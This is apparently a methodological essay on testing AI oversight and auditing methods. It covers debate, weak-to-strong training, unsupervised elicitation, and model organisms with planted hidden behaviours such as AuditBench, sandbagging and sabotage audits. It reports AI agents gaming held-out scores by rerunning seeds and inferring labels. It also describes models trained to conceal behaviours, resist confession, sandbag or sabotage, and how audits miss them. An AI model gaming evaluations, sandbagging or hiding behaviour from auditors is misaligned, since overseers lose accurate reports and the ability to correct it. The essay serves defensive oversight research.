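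In most debate tests, the judge does not know which of the two AI systems is defending the right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman (2025) reports that human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7%. The smaller figure may be more relevant to hard-to-supervise tasks, where most reviewers may start out wrong.

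Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that consultancy is a weak baseline. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer at random, so half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Almost any method that presents both sides should do better.

They also object to scoring oversight methods by the judge's accuracy, because a judge can be accurate without exercising any oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to over 90% of their school mathematics questions, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate.

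Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. Let *p*_T be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and *p*_F the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the system argue for that one. Then

ASD = log *p*_T − log *p*_F

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything believes both with probability 1, so the difference is 0.

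A small trial used 100 mathematics questions, a GPT-4o-mini judge and five AI debaters. Debate had the largest difference, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The trial used an answer key both to tell each debater which side was true and to compute the score. It also assumed that a model instructed to argue for a false answer behaves like one that is trying to deceive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and researchers can examine it more directly with models trained to have a known behaviour.

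### Weak models that supervise strong ones

In a weak-to-strong test, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then use true labels to check whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one. Burns and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 as an analogue of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

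The usual score is performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is two thirds. A team needs true labels to measure the ceiling, so it can't calculate PGR for the task it ultimately cares about, which has none.

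PGR is imprecise when the gap is narrow. With 500 test questions and independent errors in the three accuracies, the PGR in this example has a standard error of about 0.07. If the weak supervisor had scored 80% and the student had again recovered two thirds of the gap, the standard error would be about 0.19.

Errors in the true labels affect PGR differently depending on whether they are random or systematic. On two-way questions, independent random errors in the test labels pull all three accuracies towards 50% in proportion, which leaves PGR unchanged. But if the labellers share a misconception that makes 10% of the labels wrong, a ceiling model trained on such labels could learn the misconception and match all of them. A student that was always right would match only 90%. With the weak supervisor at 60%, this perfect student would have a PGR of 0.75.

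The student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes. Osooli, Batool and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in its weak teacher's blind spots. An average over all examples may hide this, so a report should separately give the student's accuracy on the questions the teacher got wrong.

The best-known recent result, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), comes from AI agents working on the problem. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chat responses people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000.

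The 0.97 came from held-out test data, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could search for whatever happened to work on those data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed a single prediction and inferred the true label from whether the score rose or fell, even though they couldn't read the labels directly.

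The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming. They could adjust settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they applied another of the top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

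They had also included test questions from different sources than the training data, a common way to catch shortcuts. In mathematics and programming, some shortcuts worked on those questions too. For example, the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, whichever competition the problem came from. They advise testing such ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Elicitation without any labels

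Unsupervised elicitation avoids the weak supervisor by using only what the model already contains. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which gives each possible set of labels a score:

*U* = α*P* − *I*

*P* is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label. *P* is the sum of these values. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the relative weight of *P* and *I*. Without *I*, the program could get a high score by labelling everything "true", which makes every label easy to predict.

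There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and has the model label it in the light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it occasionally keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
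5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled, so that it can correct early mistakes.

The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. They tested ICM mainly with Meta's Llama 3 models and compared it with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the earlier unsupervised method.

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with ICM | Accuracy with CCS |
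|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

Each supplied label in the third row came from one human annotator, while the answer key used the majority label from four. ICM therefore did better than training on ordinary human labels when both were scored against somewhat better ones.

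The blog posts meet Leike's requirements unusually well. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the answers are known, but the people Wen and colleagues recruited were right only about 60% of the time. Facts recorded elsewhere are a useful source of tasks that people cannot judge from the text alone.

Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again, a check any team can do. One of them also replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

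ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the question. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate a poem's quality with the sun.

An assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained with ICM's labels scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. But another Anthropic model gave those scores, so the comparison is only as reliable as that model's judgement. In a test with an answer key, Claude Sonnet 4 was a better judge when trained on 5,000 human labels than when trained with ICM. On two difficult parts of the test, the judge trained on human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the other judges were close to chance.

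### Three conditions that ordinary test sets leave out

In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model or a probe on easy tasks with true labels and hope that it also works on hard ones. Tests of this approach and of unsupervised elicitation have mostly used convenient datasets. Canavan and colleagues argue that many real tasks differ from these datasets in three ways: they may contain features that stand out more to the model than truth does, they may have very unequal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and they may include questions with no answer that the model could know.

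Canavan and colleagues built datasets with each of these difficulties and tried a range of methods on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Some were prompting methods, including bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then sees those labels and labels the examples again, several times over. They used it because it is similar to ICM but needs less compute. The other methods were linear probes, which score a statement by how far the model's internal activity lies in a certain direction. CCS searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. PCA takes the direction in which such pairs vary most. The easy-to-hard probe learned its direction from labelled comparisons of which number is larger.

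Canavan and colleagues added a misleading cue to school mathematics problems by inserting a sentence in which a professor endorses one of two solutions. They chose the endorsed solution at random, so the endorsement carried no information, but it cut the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Most accuracies changed by less than 5 points when they added odd punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so these methods are more likely to pick it out instead of the truth.

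Naturally occurring cues distorted the results just as much. One dataset contained politicians' statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA directions. On a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

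The effect of unequal proportions depended on the task. When the training set contained only wrong solutions to math problems, CCS and PCA did as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. With only correct solutions, both did much worse. A more realistic task was to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. That probe never used those training examples, so their proportions could not affect it.

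Even these figures may somewhat overstate performance. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore identify some safe sequences by recognising the weaker model's style, a cue that might be absent in a real attack.

For questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. They summarised this as relative confidence:

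½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

*G* stands for the scores on the mathematics tasks, and *X* for the scores on an equal mixture of mathematics and opinion tasks. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 1, the opinion scores have a variance of 0.1, and the two have the same mean, relative confidence is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the opinion scores instead vary as much as the mathematics scores, relative confidence is 50%.

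Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The causes differed. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Anyone who saw only the confident labels could not have told these opinions from facts.

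Combining many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth, helped only sometimes, as did training a probe on easy labelled examples and hard unlabelled ones together. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so ICM in its full form might do better on these datasets, though the results of the closely related method give little reason to assume so.

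### Labels that enter an unsupervised test

Even in these tests, the probes got some help from the known answers. Language models process text in successive layers, and a probe reads only one of them. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer on which CCS worked best on the original mathematics problems, which they could identify only with labels. Wen and colleagues gave CCS more help in their comparison by reporting its best accuracy across all layers for each task.

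Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose each probe's sign, because an unsupervised probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "true". They chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. For example, a probe that ranks true statements above false ones only 30% of the time has an AUROC of 0.3, and reversing its sign raises that to 0.7. Without labels, a team might use the probe with the wrong sign.

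Picking whichever sign gives the higher AUROC also inflates the scores of useless probes. If a probe contains no information and its measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, this raises its average AUROC to 0.54. The effect shrinks as the test set grows, but without labels nobody can tell which sign is better.

Canavan and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, because the probes failed even with this advantage. A positive result from the same procedure would need more caution. The team could avoid the problem by choosing the layer and sign on one proxy task and scoring the probe on another, though the sign that works for mathematics may not work for research arguments.

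### What to hold out when a method is optimised

The more often a team adjusts a method to raise its score, the less informative the score becomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner dealt with this on a large scale. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

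For each problem, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden, and the operating system blocked access to its data. This held-out benchmark differed from the others in its scenarios, subject matter or format. In the one for resistance to instructions hidden in data, for instance, the model acted as an agent using software tools.

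For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In a separate comparison, methods that agents had optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. Tricks that suit only one test are evidently less likely to succeed when a method has to improve scores on several different tests at once.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winners. They instead tested the winners on larger models and with an automated audit called Petri, in which an AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns. They did not use these results to select anything. Models trained with the winning methods still did better than untrained models in almost every audit, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

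In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier audits.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. If a score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten identical runs will be about 3 points too high on average. Human researchers who repeat a run until they like the result inflate their scores in the same way.

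To ensure the methods did not damage the models, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on three tests of general ability. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, yet every run passed the check. A team should work out in advance how large a failure its proxy test could miss.

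These successes were on problems that existing benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues say the successes may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, which includes most of the team's thousand arguments.

### Choosing proxies for a particular target

The team should first identify how its arguments could differ from those in a convenient dataset, then build proxy tasks that vary each difference separately. If the arguments often cite famous researchers, some proxy arguments should attach a famous name to the wrong conclusion and others to the right one. The difference in the method's accuracy between the two groups shows how much the name influences it. Averaging over both groups would hide most of that influence.

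Class balance needs similar treatment because it affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. Suppose a method catches 80% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If half the programs are malicious, 89% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% are malicious, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. The team should therefore test the method at several proportions of malicious programs, including some lower than it expects. If the method learns from training data, the team should vary the proportion there too.

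Some proxy tasks should include questions that have no answer, so that the team can count how often the method gives a confident verdict anyway.

As in a blind analysis, all settings should be final before anyone opens the answer key. These include the prompt, the layer and sign of a probe, the threshold for calling an argument flawed and the number of runs. The team can tune them on one set of proxies, then give the code and settings to a colleague, who scores the method once on a different set. If the result leads to changes, the next version needs a new set.

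Finally, the team should order its proxies by how closely they resemble the target and report the trend. It needs a measure of difficulty that it can also obtain for the thousand arguments, such as how often two reviewers agree. Suppose the method catches 94%, 88%, 80% and 69% of the flaws in four proxy sets on which reviewers agree 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and reviewers agree on the thousand arguments 60% of the time. A straight line through the four results predicts a catch rate of 66% on the target. But the drops between sets grow from 6 to 8 to 11 points, and a curve through the same results predicts 62%. Reporting only the average of the four would be misleading because, at 83%, it is far above both predictions.

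The extrapolation assumes that reviewers' disagreement reflects difficulty. If the reviewers overlook the same subtle flaws, they will agree on the arguments that contain them, and those arguments will look easy. The team can test this assumption on its proxies, where it knows the answers, by checking how often the reviewers were unanimous and wrong. If that happened often, the team should order the proxies by something else, such as how long specialists needed to find the flaw. The results will also differ between fields of research at the same level of difficulty, and the team should include that variation in the final uncertainty.

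## Testing a method on models with planted behaviours

Suppose an AI model judges the team's thousand arguments, and the team worries that the model detects some flaws without reporting them. Labelled arguments can't show whether this is happening, because a model that misses a flaw and a model that conceals one both return the verdict "sound". The team needs a method for detecting what a model conceals, and it needs to test that method on models when it already knows what they conceal.

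Researchers plant a behaviour in an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that teach the behaviour. Testers who have not seen the examples then try to find the behaviour. Researchers call the fine-tuned model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that nobody planted, so commutability is in doubt, as it is when an organiser adds a known amount of lead to a clean sample.

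A researcher who fine-tunes a model to plant a behaviour knows what the examples were supposed to teach, but not whether the model learned it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 models from a public collection called AuditBench. The researchers set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model did, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If a method found the behaviour in 6 of those 7 and in none of the others, its detection rate would be 86% on the models that passed and 46% on all 13. The lower figure would penalise the method for missing several behaviours that were barely present.

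### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a known problem, and other groups try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which developers use during training to predict how highly people would rate a response.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training in three stages. They first trained a model on invented documents about roughly fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited most of these biases, and finally to resist questions about its objective. The finished model also exploited the five biases they had left out of the second stage, which suggests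 that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found the objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. A team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer, but an AI agent can, because it starts each attempt afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a program ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic had also used this test to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

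The replication shows that training can greatly affect how hard a planted objective is to find. Marks and colleagues had reported that two simple techniques sometimes exposed the objective. Asking the model to write the user's next message did so in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. The replication used the same objective in a different model with somewhat different training, and both rates were close to zero in 100 samples per technique. For the first technique, this is consistent with the original result, since a 1.2% rate would produce no successes in 100 samples about 30% of the time. For the second, about 11 successes would be expected.

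### AuditBench

Testing a method on one model can't show which results depend on that model's training, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

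The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated interrogator collected admissions, and an AI model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. In the milder version of this training, the model learned from the rewritten answers. In the stronger version, which uses a technique called KTO, it also learned to avoid the original admissions. Before this training, they report, transcript-trained models confessed in about 9% of tests and document-trained models in about 51%. The stronger version reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. The 56 models cover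 every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool.

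| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
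| Results of Petri, the automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The overall averages hide a large difference between the two ways of planting behaviours. Continuing plain text with a helper's prompts succeeded on 87% of the document-trained models with milder training against confessions and 83% of those with stronger training. Its overall success rate was 58%, so it must have succeeded on only about 31% of the transcript-trained models. On a benchmark with only document-trained models, this tool would have scored 85%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply produce more such documents when it continues plain text, in which case the tool is partly detecting how the researchers planted the behaviour.

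Tools that examine or change internal activity showed a similar pattern. The five averaged 47% on document-trained models with the milder training, against 40% for chat alone, but did worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, transcript-trained models with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools reduced the agent's success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same divide for a newer method that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. This method beat earlier ones on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained models.

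Each success rate comes from 896 runs, which would give a standard error of about 1.6 points if the runs were independent. But they cover only 14 behaviours. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found others, the standard error when estimating success on new behaviours would be about 13 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable because every tool was tested on the same behaviours.

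Allowing ten guesses also makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. An agent that ignored the model and always listed the same ten of the 14 behaviours would score 71%, more than the best tool. Haiku 4.5 did not have the list, but developers who tune their own agents on AuditBench will know it. A team that uses the benchmark should therefore add a few behaviours of its own. (Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools, which may slightly favour the tools on those models.)

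### A tool's accuracy and its use to an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output on a model pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs in which the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. The helper model closed much of this gap by generating varied prompts automatically.

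Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half the time it did so to test ideas from Petri. Changing a model's internal activity to make it more "honest" often led it to confess to problems it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent could also miss the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, found features related to competitive programming. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

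A tool's accuracy and an audit's success rate are different quantities. A probe that correctly ranks 95% of pairs may add nothing if the investigator ignores it or is misled by its errors. The team should therefore test the whole procedure with the same people or agents that will do the real audit. It should also repeat the test when it changes agents, since a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

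### Models that hide an ability

Researchers use similar models to test capability elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover the ability without the password. Recovery was less reliable when the researchers could only judge answers, not demonstrate them.

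The model's score with the password is a ceiling, as in a weak-to-strong test, so researchers can calculate how much of the hidden ability an elicitation method recovers. They have no such ceiling for a model that may be hiding an ability of its own accord. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* also acknowledges that natural elicitation failures may differ from planted ones.

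Some of these tests are too easy. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models that keep secrets, and found that several techniques helped auditors discover those secrets. In one family, the model helps the user guess a word that it must not mention. Later investigators could learn a lot about these models just by chatting with them, because the models openly described the game.

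Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, propose three requirements for a useful test. The model should withhold only what its overseer could not have found alone, keep withholding it under elicitation, and still possess the knowledge. If a few rounds of questioning can extract the secret, success is evidence that the model organism is weak, not that the method is strong, and if training destroyed the knowledge, failure is not evidence against the method. Finke and colleagues trained a model that met these requirements better than earlier ones. Ten rounds of questioning recovered much of what a password-locked model was hiding, but recovered nothing from their model.

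They also applied each method to the original model, which hid nothing. Elicitation by further training reduced that model's score to less than half. Without this control, a tester might have mistaken damage from the elicitation for successful concealment. Longer training did eventually overcome their model's concealment. They had also trained the model to resist several of the tested methods, so its resistance to other methods is uncertain.

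### Clean models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. That requires clean models, and two blind tests with clean models had very different outcomes.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), two of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they scored low on some tests despite being able to do better. The other three were clean, though two of them had harmless peculiarities such as using too many double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours, during which they could not retrain the models. They flagged one sandbagging model and all three clean ones, and recommended the other sandbagging model as the only one fit for release. They classified one model in five correctly, but would have appeared to get one in two right if the test had left out the clean models.

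With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored the sandbagging models' performance on it, but sometimes improved clean models too. This training was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and a team should validate the two uses separately.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two clean ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1-in-32 chance of happening by random guessing. Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the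 other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts, which had too little effect on the averages to stand out.

This was an easier test, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they did. Both clean models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a false report while monitoring another system. With better-behaved clean models, the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on which clean models the team includes, and these should be as unusual as the harmless models it expects to audit.

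As with the malicious programs, most alarms can be false when the problem is rare. Suppose a method detects 90% of affected models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and 1 model in 100 is affected. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 9 of the 10 affected ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

The method would still be useful for deciding where to look. An alarm raises the probability of a problem from 1% to 8%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. If a second method with the same error rates were applied to the 108 flagged models, it would flag about 8 of the affected ones and 10 of the clean ones, so 45% of the models flagged twice would have the problem. This assumes that the two methods make independent errors. If both react to double negatives, the second alarm adds little information.

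For half of all single alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. Few tests have come close to establishing a rate that low. If a method raises no false alarms on two clean models, the 95% upper limit for its false-alarm rate is still 78%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Planting a behaviour by narrow training can leave traces in a model that have little to do with the behaviour itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they were made from, using only the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference still revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it translated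 into words related to cooking.

An agent that received this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A method that relies on such traces could therefore do very well on planted behaviours but fail on a model whose problem arose during broad training.

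Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model trained only on examples about baking can improve its predictions by always favouring baking slightly. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also weakened the planted belief in some models, so a more realistic model organism may contain less to find. They recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without removing the planted behaviour.

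Some models repeat their training data. When document-trained AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B were run without their usual instructions, 15% of replies mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of those replies, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. About half of these unrelated replies, or an estimated 3% of all replies, also described the hidden behaviour as a fact. An auditor can search for such leaks by generating many texts and selecting those to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a comparison model does. This search may find nothing in a deceptive model that was never trained on a description of its own deception.

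Fine-tuning can also cause wider damage. Several model organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they were trained from, even when their scores on knowledge tests hardly change. A tester may then notice that something is wrong without finding the planted behaviour. This matters less for AuditBench's main results, which come from the Llama versions, but those models have also had narrow training.

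*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organism. It proposes checking whether the model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural. These checks can expose a bad model organism, but they can't show that one is representative, because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to compare it with.

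### What each kind of model organism can support

How serious these problems are depends on what a model organism is for. Worst-case model organisms are meant to be harder than any model the method will be used on in practice, so a method that succeeds on them should also succeed on real models. The weak point is the claim that they are harder, because questioning can fail to expose a planted behaviour that still leaves obvious traces in the model's internal activity. The team has to defend that claim separately for each method.

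Researchers create natural model organisms by making small, realistic changes to ordinary training and observing what happens. For example, they might reward a model when its written reasoning looks harmless to a monitor. If the model learns to hide its intentions, the experiment shows that such training can produce the problem, but not how often real training will. Failing to find the problem does not rule it out.

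Researchers construct model organisms by trying to build the kind of system people fear, for example by training a model to pursue a secret goal. They then study these models to learn how such a system might behave. Their conclusions are more credible if models built in several unrelated ways behave alike, because the shared behaviour is less likely to come from one training recipe.

A catch rate from any of these tests describes only the models tested. Extending it to other models requires an argument about what they have in common with the tested models, and behaviours that nobody planted for the test can provide some evidence for that argument.

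### Censorship as a natural test

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers chose 90 questions and compiled an answer key of more than 1,500 facts, using responses from an uncensored model and checks by another model.

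Several techniques worked well on the two main models, including having the model continue plain text, showing it 16 earlier questions with truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. With ten attempts per question, honesty training raised the share of facts that one model revealed from 26% to 73%. No technique eliminated false answers.

Some of the rankings match AuditBench's. Having the model continue plain text was among the best techniques in both studies, and sparse autoencoders helped little in either. However, having the model write the user's messages was AuditBench's second-best tool when a helper supplied the prompts, but it made the censored models' answers less honest than ordinary questioning did.

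Different tasks may explain the difference. The task in AuditBench is to identify a model's behaviour, and the user messages a model invents can reveal what sort of user triggers that behaviour. For instance, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic. Casademunt and colleagues already knew which subjects the models censored and wanted the facts, which invented questions seldom contain. A team should therefore compare methods on natural cases that pose the same kind of problem as its target.

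Censorship is natural only in the sense that nobody introduced it to test auditing methods. The models' developers trained it in deliberately, and the true answers are widely available, so results on censored models are weak evidence about a model that conceals something without having been deliberately trained to. AI models also produced the answer key, and they could make the same mistakes about the censored subjects.

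### A test for the team's judge

To test its method for detecting concealed flaws, the team could ask a colleague to make 16 altered copies of the judge, each of which fails to report one kind of flaw, such as a missing control group. The colleague would train half the copies on documents and half on transcripts, mix unrelated text into the training data, and vary how the copies are trained not to confess. Before the test, someone outside the investigating group would check that each copy still recognises its flaw but usually fails to report it, and would discard any copy that doesn't meet conditions set in advance.

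The colleague would also make 30 clean copies, fine-tuned a similar amount on harmless material, so that the investigators couldn't succeed merely by detecting fine-tuning. Some should have odd but innocent habits. If the method raised no false alarms on the 30, the 95% upper limit for its false-alarm rate would be about 10%. At that rate, only 8% of alarms were real in the earlier example.

The investigators would receive all the copies under random names, without knowing how many were altered or what kinds of flaw they concealed. They would set their tools, time limit and alarm threshold beforehand, and examine each copy separately, because in a real audit they would have only one model to judge. For each copy, they would record the probability that it conceals a flaw and name the flaw they suspect. An alarm for the wrong reason would count separately from a correct identification.

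The report should give a separate catch rate for each way of planting the behaviour. If the method caught all eight document-trained copies and two of the eight transcript-trained ones, the average of 63% would describe neither group. The team cannot know which group a naturally deceptive judge would resemble more closely, so it should not rely on the higher rate.

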